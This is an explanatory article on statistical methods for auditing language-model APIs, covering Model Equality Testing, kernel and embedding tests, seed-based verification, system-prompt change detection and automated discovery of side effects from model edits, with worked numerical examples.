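It can be useful to test whether two sources differ at all before trying to describe how they differ. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies run these models and sell access through an *API*, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. Customers can't see what runs behind an *endpoint*, the address at which a company offers one model. To save money, the company may have *quantised* the model (stored each weight with fewer bits). It may also have retrained the model, added a watermark (a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies the text later) or substituted a cheaper model.

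*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two groups of texts, one generated from the published weights and the other from the endpoint, using the same prompts and settings. Earlier audits had mostly compared scores on short-answer benchmarks at temperature zero, which shows only whether the two sources have the same most likely tokens.

### Why exact matching fails

The most direct test is to count how often each complete text occurs in each group. This works for one-word answers, but longer texts almost never repeat, because Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10²⁵⁵ different texts of 50 tokens. Without repeats, the counts provide no evidence about whether the sources differ.

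Gao and colleagues tried exact matching with ten texts per prompt from each source. When the models continued Wikipedia passages, the test detected quantisation to 4 or 8 bits, or a watermark, only 4 to 5% of the time, which is no more often than a test at the 5% level could raise false alarms when the two sources are the same. On programming prompts, it detected 4-bit quantisation 77% of the time, presumably because a model often writes the same short piece of code twice.

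### Similarity within and between groups

Texts that are not identical can still be similar. A *kernel* is a function k that gives every pair of texts a similarity score. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares similarity within each group to similarity between the groups:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are independent texts from source A, b and b′ are independent texts from source B, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The kernel determines a class of scoring functions, and the square root of the quantity defined here is the largest gap in average score that any function in the class can produce between the sources. Many statisticians call that gap the MMD, so they call the quantity here the squared MMD.

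Gao and colleagues mainly used the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Only pairs of texts from the same prompt count. Suppose each source has answered one prompt three times:

| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| the cat sat | a cat slept |
| the cat ran | a dog slept |
| the dog sat | a dog ran |

In group A, the three pairs of texts match at 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The average in group B is also 5/3. The nine pairs that take one text from each group have five matches in total, an average of 5/9. The estimate is therefore

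5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 5/9 = 20/9 ≈ 2.22.

Every text in group A begins with "the" and every text in group B begins with "a", but exact matching would give zero because no text occurs twice.

This calculation leaves out the comparison of each text with itself, as does the standard unbiased estimate in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026). The estimate averages exactly zero over the ten ways of splitting these six texts into two groups of three. The average would be 1.33 if we included the self-comparisons, which always match at all three positions. Leaving them out therefore avoids the upward bias described above for the total variation distance, although the estimate can be negative.

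The real split gives the largest value of the ten, so the p-value from a permutation test is 0.1. With only six texts, no difference, however large, could be significant at the 5% level.

### How often the test detects known changes

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on models they had altered. They asked five models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and stopped each continuation at 50 tokens. With an average of 10 texts per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4%. The table gives the share of simulated tests that reported a difference from the original model, which used 32 bits per weight. The last column compares the original with itself.

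| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |

Power was much lower against 16-bit weights and rose only slowly with more texts. It also depended on the prompts. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected 4-bit quantisation 49% of the time with English passages alone and 100% with French ones.

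The researchers then retrained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 texts. The test detected the change more than half the time after just one pass through the data, which took 42 small updates, even when the training texts were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

Models from different families divide text into different tokens, so the researchers compared texts character by character to detect substitutions. The test caught every swap between families. Between Llama models, its power ranged from 53% to 100%. It detected the replacement of Llama-3.1 8B 76% of the time when the substitute was the older Llama-3 8B, and 75% of the time when it was the larger Llama-3.1 70B. Comparing characters reduces power because a text has many more characters than tokens. For 4-bit quantisation of Llama-3 8B, power fell from 93% with tokens to 38% with characters, but using 50 texts per prompt raised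 it to about 100%.

### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues next audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered four Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each audit. An endpoint failed only if its texts differed at the 1% significance level from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks.

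Two of the eleven were close to the cut-off, with 58% and 59% of the repeated tests finding a difference. A pass was also weak evidence for the smaller models, because under the audit's rules the test detected 8-bit quantisation in none of the simulations for Llama-3 8B and in 12% of those for Llama-3.1 8B. Together AI had disclosed that it quantised models, yet all its endpoints passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, but according to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

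Reading the texts gave some idea of what had changed at Perplexity. One prompt ended in the middle of a reference to a book of interviews. In three continuations, the original Llama-3 8B gave two different publishers and dates, and once gave none. Perplexity's version named St. Martin's Press and 1988 all three times. The researchers suggest that Perplexity's version was drawing from a less varied distribution. A lower temperature would have this effect. In simulations the test detected temperature changes almost every time, but it can't distinguish them from changes to the weights.

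### Later audits

In a later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They identified 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used. They tested 24 endpoints from three services by comparing their answers with the characteristic output of known models, and 11 failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers.

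*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model may repeatedly give an answer that other models do not. On six reselling platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints were inconsistent with the official model. The failure rates in these audits do not form a trend, because the researchers tested different kinds of services with different tests.

An endpoint can also change over time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) compared the output of 53 endpoints with earlier output from the same endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

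Their method looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens disappears from the output. This sensitivity makes the method useful for detecting any change, but a poor measure of how large the change is. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $2 a year with this method and $67 with Model Equality Testing, which is slightly less accurate.

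Some endpoints also return the logarithms of the token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses them to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, and it can do so from one output token per request.

### Why an unchanged model can fail

A provider can change the distribution of texts without changing the model. Many providers add a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the customer's request. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paired each of five models with each of three system prompts, leaving the weights unchanged. The prompts were a single space, a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five with only a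 space. It also reported a difference for eight of nine commercial endpoints. The input token counts that the provider reported suggest that five of the nine endpoints add hidden text.

These results are false alarms only if the question is whether the provider has swapped the model. The system prompt is part of the source, and the distribution of texts may well have changed, as the test indicates.

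A tester can set the threshold high enough for honest variations to pass, but then the test may miss real substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 200 requests, Model Equality Testing calibrated this way on short responses had no power to detect a provider that sent 10% of its requests to another model.

A detected change may also be too small to matter. On the programming prompts, every repeated test found a difference between Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B and the reference models. Yet the Fireworks version solved 68% of the problems and the 32-bit reference solved 67%, while Perplexity's version solved only 6%. The 16-bit model, also an accepted reference in the audit, solved 39%, so an endpoint could lose 28 points of accuracy and still match an accepted reference. Across pairs of endpoints and model versions, the estimated MMD explained about 39% of the variation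 in the size of the accuracy gap.

### The kernel decides which changes count

With the Hamming kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose one source writes "Ann won" and "Bob lost" equally often, and another writes "Ann lost" and "Bob won" equally often. The sources never produce the same text, but each word is equally common at each position in both. The Hamming MMD is therefore exactly zero and can't reveal the difference however many texts are sampled, although exact matching would find it quickly.

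The kernel can also make a trivial change look large. If a source starts beginning its answers with "Well", every later token shifts by one, and two otherwise identical texts may no longer match at any position.

Exact matching can detect any difference in distribution if it has enough texts, but the number needed may be impractical. The weak result for 16-bit weights illustrates the trade-off, since other tests reached full power against this change with enough texts, while the Hamming test improved only slowly.

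A tester interested in one behaviour can build the kernel around it. If the kernel records only whether an answer is correct, the test detects only changes in accuracy. Wang and colleagues instead compared which tool a model chose when several could do the same job, such as three calendar programs. Their test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, and the added system prompts caused a false alarm in one of the 15 cases.

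Another option is to test chosen features of the text separately, as Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) did in *You've Changed*. They had models write reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as emotional tone and variety of words. They compared each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of only averages, and corrected for the number of tests. A positive result shows which feature changed, but the method cannot detect a change that affects none of the chosen features.

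### Sharing random numbers between sources

All these tests have to separate real differences from sampling noise. Anyone who controls how the tokens are drawn can remove part of that noise. One common way to draw a token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same random numbers. Two identical models would then produce identical texts, so any difference between the texts would have to come from the models.

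Suppose that one source answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.6 and another with a probability of 0.7. If each has its own random numbers, their answers differ 46% of the time. With shared numbers, whenever the first source answers "Yes", so does the second, and they differ only 10% of the time. For a fixed prompt, the variances of the difference have a simple relationship:

variance with separate numbers = variance with shared numbers + 2 × covariance

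In this example, 0.45 = 0.09 + 2 × 0.18, so sharing the numbers gives the same precision with a fifth as many texts. Sharing does not reduce how much the true gap varies from prompt to prompt (ω² in Miller's formula), so a study still needs enough prompts.

Using the same random numbers to generate answers from two small Llama models reduced the number of texts needed to compare them by 40% in experiments on multiple-choice computer science questions. The reduction was as high as 75% for very similar models. There was almost no reduction for very different models, because the same random numbers no longer led to related answers.

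Sharing random numbers can change rankings that count how often one model's answer beats another's, even though it doesn't change the expected difference in average scores. Suppose "Yes" is the better answer in the example above. With separate numbers, the weaker source wins 18% of comparisons by luck and the stronger one wins 28%. With shared numbers, the weaker source never wins and the stronger one wins 10%. The gap is 10 points in both cases.

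With three or more models, this can reverse the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, on which three models succeed 70%, 69% and 69.5% of the time on average. Ranked by average win rate, the first model comes last with separate random numbers and first with shared ones. Only the shared ranking matches the success rates in this example. Ranking by wins minus losses would give that order under both methods, at least when only two answers are possible.

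The effect also appeared in a test where GPT-4o judged answers to 500 open-ended questions. Llama-3.1 8B and its 8-bit version tied for first place with separate numbers, but the original ranked first alone with shared numbers.

This method requires the next-token probabilities of both models, so it does not work with an endpoint that returns only text. The models also need the same vocabulary, which is always the case when comparing one model under two different prompts.

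### Checking a text against a seed

With shared random numbers, a verifier can also check a single text against a reference model. Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and anyone with the same seed and procedure can reproduce them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a provider ran the model it advertised. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers from the seed to the model's values for the possible next tokens, and the token with the highest total is the expected one. If the provider's token matches it, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the two tokens' totals, up to a maximum. The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens.

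More than 98% of tokens from an honest provider matched. The match is not perfect because different hardware adds numbers in a different order and rounds them slightly differently. DiFR could distinguish 4-bit models from honestly served ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The Hamming test detected 4-bit quantisation of Llama-3 8B 93% of the time using about 12,500 tokens from each source, although the two experiments used different models and measures of success. DiFR typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits.

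The seed also makes cheating harder. A dishonest provider could adjust the temperature of a quantised model until its average statistics looked normal. This adjustment evaded a simpler check based on the average log-probability of the tokens, but not DiFR. Karvonen and colleagues argue that tests such as Model Equality Testing share the simpler check's weakness, but they did not try the attack on Model Equality Testing.

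DiFR needs the model's weights, the provider's exact sampling procedure and the seed for each request. Outsiders therefore can't use it on closed models, although the owners of those models can use it to check their own systems. At temperature zero the verifier needs no seed, but a provider could run the advertised model only for those requests and a different model for the rest.

In November 2025, the researchers tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with what those providers advertised, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older system prompt and an older version of the chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. The researchers think this probably explains much of these two providers' divergence, but they did not measure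 how much.

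## One model, two prompts: testing whether the answers changed

An outdated system prompt can change what an endpoint returns even if the model is the right one. People who write prompts often want to measure such effects, for instance whether telling a model to act as a nurse changes its medical advice. The simplest check, asking a question once with each prompt, can't show whether the prompt had an effect, because answers to the same prompt also vary. If a model recommends a statin in 60% of its answers about a certain patient, two answers to the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. If a new prompt raises the rate to 80%, an old answer and a new one will disagree 44% of the time, which is less often than if the prompt had changed nothing.

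*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares many answers to each prompt, using a method called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*. The method needs only the answers, so it also works on closed models.

### From answers to a p-value

The method has five steps:

1. Collect *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the changed one.
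2. Convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a separate model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists.
3. Compute the *cosine similarity* of pairs of answers, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. One set of similarities covers all pairs of original answers, and a second set covers all pairs of one original and one new answer.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets are. This is the effect size.
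5. Run a permutation test, reshuffling the answers between the two groups and repeating steps 3 and 4 each time.

For step 4, the researchers use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose all three answers to the original prompt recommend a statin, while one of the three new answers recommends a statin and the other two recommend a diet. For simplicity, call the similarity between two answers "high" if they give the same advice and "low" otherwise. All three similarities among the original answers are high, as are three of the nine between original and new answers. P is therefore (1, 0), Q is (1/3, 2/3), and the divergence is about 0.46. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six answers as the first group. In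 four of them, the first group contains only statin answers, and only these give a divergence as large as 0.46, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.2.

With 20 splits, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. Five answers per prompt give 252 splits and a minimum p-value of about 0.004. Rauba and colleagues do not report *k* for their experiments, but some of their p-values are below 0.001, which requires at least seven answers per prompt in an exact test.

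The method does not use the similarities among the new answers, so it can miss some changes. Suppose the original prompt produces statin and diet answers equally often, and the new prompt always produces statin answers. Half the pairs of original answers agree, and so do half the pairs of one original and one new answer. The two sets of similarities have the same expected distribution, so collecting more answers does not help the test detect the change. The maximum mean discrepancy would detect it because it also uses the similarities among the new answers. The *energy distance*, a related measure, would detect it too. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the energy distance to monitor commercial endpoints.

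### Shuffling answers, not similarities

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) described an earlier version of the method that shuffled the similarities. The published version shuffles the answers instead, because similarities that involve the same answer are correlated.

Shuffling the similarities instead of the answers can make a chance difference look significant. Suppose we have ten answers per prompt, which give 45 similarities within the first group and 100 between the groups. Nineteen of the 20 answers are alike, and the odd one is an answer to the new prompt. It produces ten low similarities between the groups. If we shuffled the 145 similarities, all ten low ones would land in the set of 100 only about 2% of the time, so we would report a significant change. But all ten come from one answer, which was equally likely to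 be in either group if changing the prompt had no effect. Shuffling the answers therefore gives a p-value of 0.5.

### Doctors, comedians and a robot from the future

In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a healthcare question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to alter them. The table gives the effect sizes, along with any p-values below 0.05. The first two columns of numbers use OpenAI's ada-002 embedding model, and the last uses another embedding model, Jasper.

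| Role | GPT-4, ada-002 | GPT-3.5, ada-002 | GPT-3.5, Jasper (all p < 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Comedian | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 (p < 0.05) | 0.04 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28 (p < 0.01) | 0.28 (p < 0.05) | 0.14 |
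| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 (p < 0.01) | 0.48 |

With ada-002, none of the eight results for medical roles in the two GPT models was significant, while five of the eight for other roles were. In seven smaller models, 7 of 28 results for medical roles were significant, as were 6 of 28 for other roles. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust, but the results for individual models are mixed. Llama-3.1 8B followed the expected pattern, with no significant changes for medical roles and three for other roles. Two other small models showed no significant change for any role, perhaps because they did not follow the instruction or because their answers varied too much for the test to detect an effect. Across all 72 tests, chance alone would produce three or four significant results.

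The effect sizes for medical roles are around 0.2 with ada-002, but this does not mean that those roles changed the answers. Like the total variation distance, the divergence between two small samples is above zero even when nothing has changed. The 2024 version has a more useful comparison, where Rauba and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning. The average effect size was 0.23 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for GPT-3.5, about the same as for "doctor".

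Whether "doctor" counts as a change depends on the embedding model. All eight roles were significant with each of the three alternatives to ada-002 that were tested. The effect sizes are more informative here than the p-values. With Jasper, "child" has about seven times the effect of "doctor", while the robot from the future has a smaller effect than "doctor". The results also depend on the distance measure. All eight roles were significant with three versions of the energy distance, but only two were significant with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the same comparison.

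Results also varied with the length of the prompt. At 800 and 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect. At 600 tokens, "medical practitioner" had an effect of 0.45, the largest at any length, and "comedian" had only 0.18. So a conclusion about a role drawn from one healthcare question may not hold for another.

In the second case study, the researchers described patients to the models and asked for advice on heart disease under British guidelines. Some edits to the descriptions, such as a new name for the patient, should not alter the advice, but others, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group, should. A good model's answers change significantly after many of the relevant edits and few of the irrelevant ones. Phi-3 was the best choice for a user who accepts false positives in 1% of the irrelevant edits, and Mistral 7B was the best for one who accepts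 5%.

In the third case study, the prompt stayed the same and the model changed. Only Llama-3.1 8B and the very small SmolLM-135M differed significantly from GPT-4. In the 2024 version, the average p-value was 0.10 for GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, and 0.37 for MagicPrompt, a model for writing image-generation prompts. Their answers are very unlikely to have resembled GPT-4's, so the test probably had too little power to detect large differences.

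### Has someone changed the system prompt?

Companies can steer a model through its system prompt, which users usually don't see. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts. Chauvin and colleagues attribute these changes to rogue employees or bad updates.

Levin and colleagues designed *Prompt Detective*, a test of whether two groups of answers come from different system prompts. They wanted to help companies find out whether someone had copied their prompts. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use the same test to look for ideological steering.

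The tester chooses several questions, called task prompts, and collects *k* answers to each question under each system prompt. The test converts the answers to embeddings, averages all the embeddings from each system prompt, and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages. It then runs a permutation test on this similarity, swapping answers between the system prompts only if they answer the same task prompt.

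Shuffling across task prompts would be wrong because answers to different questions are not interchangeable, even if the system prompts are identical. Suppose answers average 100 words for one question and 300 for another, with a standard deviation of 20 words for both. A new system prompt adds 20 words to every answer, and the tester collects ten answers to each question under each system prompt. If we shuffle within each question, the two groups typically differ by about 7 words, so the real difference of 20 is easy to detect. If we shuffle across questions, one group often gets more of the long answers by chance. The typical difference rises to about 33 words, and more than half the shuffles produce a larger difference than the real one.

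This mistake hides real changes when both groups contain the same number of answers to each question. When the numbers differ, it can also cause false alarms, because a group with more answers to the second question will have longer answers regardless of the system prompt.

Prompt Detective averages over all the questions before comparing the groups, so if a new system prompt shifts the answers to two questions in opposite directions, the shifts can cancel out. Leshin and colleagues also shuffle within each prompt, but they compute an energy distance for each prompt and then add up the distances, so opposite shifts do not cancel.

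### Looking for ideological steering

Kröger and Barkett tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 with pairs of short system prompts. In the first experiment, one prompt in each pair was neutral and the other added a religious outlook, such as that of a Buddhist or an atheist. The questions were general, for example whether religious traditions should influence national laws. The test detected 73 of 77 changes in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4. For each model, it raised one false alarm among 23 control pairs with identical system prompts.

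The second experiment was meant to be harder. The altered prompts described the model as sympathetic to a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the Moon landing was faked, and many included an instruction to keep this view implicit. The questions covered general political topics, such as inequality and education, and did not mention the theory. The test still detected 61 or 62 of 62 changes in each model, with at most one false alarm among 38 controls.

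Kröger and Barkett also edited the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4, adding a conservative Christian outlook. The test detected the change in all 37 trials and raised no false alarms in 13 controls. All 37 trials used the same edit, so they don't show how often the test would detect others.

None of these results shows that the test responds to ideology in particular. The altered prompts were also longer than the neutral ones and assigned the model an identity, and no control prompt added a sentence without ideological content. A sentence about a love of gardening might also have produced a significant result. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem and note that, in Levin and colleagues' work, even typos in a system prompt caused detectable shifts.

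An auditor who runs a separate test every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues repeatedly compare a model with one baseline, combine the evidence, and report a change only when the total passes a threshold. In their trials, their method detected a different model, version or level of quantisation at the first check after the change, but needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

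### Two dots in a name

Two different prompts almost never give exactly the same distribution of answers, so the null hypothesis is almost always false. Given enough answers, a test that is sensitive to the difference will reject it, even if the edit is as trivial as a typing error.

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. Writing the name as "R.A. Fisher" raised the share of "yes" answers from 87.0% to 94.8%. They collected 168,700 answers to each version, but about 210 would have been enough for 80% power, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

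The effect size is more informative than the p-value, but it needs a baseline. If two dots can shift the answers by 8 percentage points, a persona that shifts them by 8 points may matter no more than punctuation. A suitable baseline is the effect of paraphrasing the prompt. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on medical questions in which 14 of 24 effects were larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

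Acharyya and colleagues build such a comparison into the null hypothesis. The user lists rewordings that should not matter, such as "Professor Ronald A. Fisher worked as a biostatistician", and the test estimates the share of "yes" answers for a random selection of them. It reports a change only if the new prompt's share differs by more than a threshold from the share for every selected rewording. In one run, the procedure selected 26 rewordings and a threshold of 8.5 percentage points.

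This test flagged the dots far less often than an ordinary test would with so many answers. It could still detect a change from "statistician" to "geneticist", and it was more sensitive to a change to "eugenicist". But the result depends on the user's list, and someone else might object that a biostatistician is not quite a statistician. The experiment took about 20 million answers and cost about $200. The method handles only yes-or-no questions.

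For longer answers, Acharyya and colleagues compared embeddings with an energy test. With 100 answers per prompt, the test still flagged the dots more often than they wanted. Embeddings reduce the influence of wording, but they do not solve the problem of trivial changes.

Rauba and colleagues intend their test to detect only changes in meaning. They give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which recommend the same treatment and should count as the same answer. They accept that a non-significant result does not show that two distributions of texts are identical.

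This is a reasonable aim, but it depends on the embedding capturing the parts of the meaning that matter to the user. An embedding model might give "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" almost the same embedding, so a test based on it could easily miss a tenfold change in dose. The test might also find a difference when one group of answers has a childlike tone but the medical advice is the same. Before relying on a negative result, an analyst can edit some answers to include a change that would matter and check that the test detects it.

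## Edited and retrained models: proposing differences and checking them on new prompts

Someone who edits or retrains a model usually checks that the intended change worked. Side effects are harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what they will be. A test on embeddings may show that the answers changed, but not how. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that writes sentences describing the changes and tests each one on prompts that weren't used to write it.

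### From prompts to a tested sentence

The pipeline compares an original model with a modified one in six steps:

1. Sort the prompts into *contexts*, each containing prompts on similar subjects. A clustering algorithm does this using embeddings, unless the prompts already come in categories.
2. Have both models answer the same prompts under the same settings.
3. Divide the prompts in each context into two parts, one for proposing a description and one for checking it.
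4. Show a strong language model (GPT-5) about 20 answers from each model and ask how their content differs, in at most 100 words.
5. Show a cheaper judge (Qwen3-Next) the description and one held-out answer with its prompt, without revealing which model wrote it. The judge rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the original model as opposed to the modified one. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, half from each model.
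6. Test whether the ratings separate the two models, and control the false discovery rate at 5% across all the descriptions.

Giving both models the same prompts prevents a difference in subject matter from looking like a difference between the models. Grouping the prompts by subject encourages descriptions that hold for a range of related prompts rather than for one odd prompt. The judge must not be told which model wrote each answer, because it could then rate the answers correctly without using the description. The correction in the last step is needed because the pipeline tests up to 135 descriptions at once.

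A language model then summarises the validated descriptions as a list of themes. Proposing and checking one description costs about nine cents.

### How well the ratings separate two models

The pipeline measures separation by the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we draw one answer from each model at random, the AUC is the probability that the judge rates the original model's answer higher, with ties counting as half. Medical researchers use the same measure, which *powerROC* (2025) defines as the probability that a prediction model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with a condition than to a random person without it.

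Suppose the judge rates three answers from the original model 90, 70 and 40, and three from the modified model 60, 30 and 20. The original model's answer has the higher rating in eight of the nine pairs, all except 40 against 60, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A description that didn't distinguish the two models would give about 0.5.

The *Mann–Whitney test* turns this into a p-value. It works like a permutation test on the order of the ratings. Two of the 20 ways to split these six ratings into two groups of three give an AUC of at least 8/9, so the p-value is 0.1. Only the order matters, so the result is the same whether a judge uses the whole scale or puts every answer between 60 and 70.

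If a judge could answer only yes or no, the AUC would be 0.5 plus half the gap between the two rates. An AUC of 0.6 would then correspond to a gap of 20 percentage points, and 0.94 to a gap of 88 points.

With *N* ratings, the smallest significant AUC is approximately

0.5 + z / √(3N),

where z depends on the significance threshold. If only one of 135 descriptions captures a real difference, it has to pass a threshold of 0.00037, for which z is about 3.37. It then needs an AUC of 0.72 with 80 ratings, or 0.60 with 400. The threshold is less strict when many descriptions succeed. In one experiment with 120 ratings per description, 108 of the 135 passed, and the weakest had an AUC of 0.59. On its own, a description would have needed 0.68.

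### Why the split has to follow the prompts

In step 3, all answers to a prompt go into the same part. If the answers were split at random instead, the judge would still rate only texts that the proposing model had not seen, but many of them would answer the same prompts as the texts it had seen.

The problem is most serious when a prompt has many answers. One of the prompt sets, TruthfulQA, contains only 817 questions about common misconceptions, so Pope and colleagues collected 20 to 100 answers to each. One question asks what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. Suppose the modified model often mentions a grandmother's warning when answering this question but no other. If both parts contained answers to this question, the proposing model could describe the mention of a grandmother as a difference, and that description would hold for the held-out answers but fail on every new question.

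More answers to the same questions would not correct the error. Suppose we consider 100 properties, and for each one the true gap between the models varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points but averages zero over all questions of this type. On any ten questions, the average gap for a property will typically be about 9 points from zero, and the largest of the 100 average gaps will be about 24 points. If we check that property on new answers to the same ten questions, we will find a gap of about 24 points again, but on ten new questions we should expect a gap of zero.

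Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect of a similar mistake on a test for Parkinson's disease, using 195 voice recordings from 32 people. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.89 when they split the data by recording, but 0.69 when they split it by person and changed nothing else. Splitting by recording allowed the same person's recordings to be in both the training and test data, so the classifier could partly rely on recognising individual voices.

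A bad split can also make results look worse than they are. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a classifier trained on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data, and accuracy was 24%, well below chance. When the pairs stayed together, accuracy was 56%. Repeating a wrong split only makes the wrong estimate more stable, as *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out.

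Whether a split is wrong depends on the claim. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) counts dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. A researcher could therefore split by answer to study only these 817 questions, but has to split by question to learn how the models differ on questions of this kind.

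Splitting by prompt does not make the held-out answers independent. Each TruthfulQA context has about 54 questions, some of them reserved for proposing differences, while the judge rates up to 400 answers per description. Many of these answers must share a question, but the Mann–Whitney test treats each as separate evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes this as a known error, pseudoreplication, and cites Miller's remedy of averaging the scores for each question before computing the standard error. The p-values for TruthfulQA are therefore probably too small. The largest prompt set avoids the problem because each of its prompts has only one answer per model.

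### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline finds a known change by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer like a certain kind of person. They used 36 personas, including a Buddhist, a narcissist, a supporter of gun rights and someone interested in music. Each persona had a matching set of statements, or context, and the prompts asked the model whether it would say a given statement. For each persona, the researchers excluded its own context, which left 35, and ran the experiment four times.

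On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed validation. Their mean AUC was 0.94 on held-out prompts from the same context and 0.88 on prompts from other contexts. The second figure matters because statements within a context can be very similar, so new prompts from the same context may be an easy test.

The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether each description named the planted persona. Every run had at least one match, and on average 65% of the contexts produced one. The 65% is much better evidence than the fact that every run had a match, because each run had up to 35 chances to produce one. If Gemini wrongly accepted 5% of descriptions, at least one would pass by mistake in 83% of runs.

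The matching is uncertain. On a sample of 60 descriptions, two of the researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time. One agreed with the matching model 83% of the time, and the other 77%.

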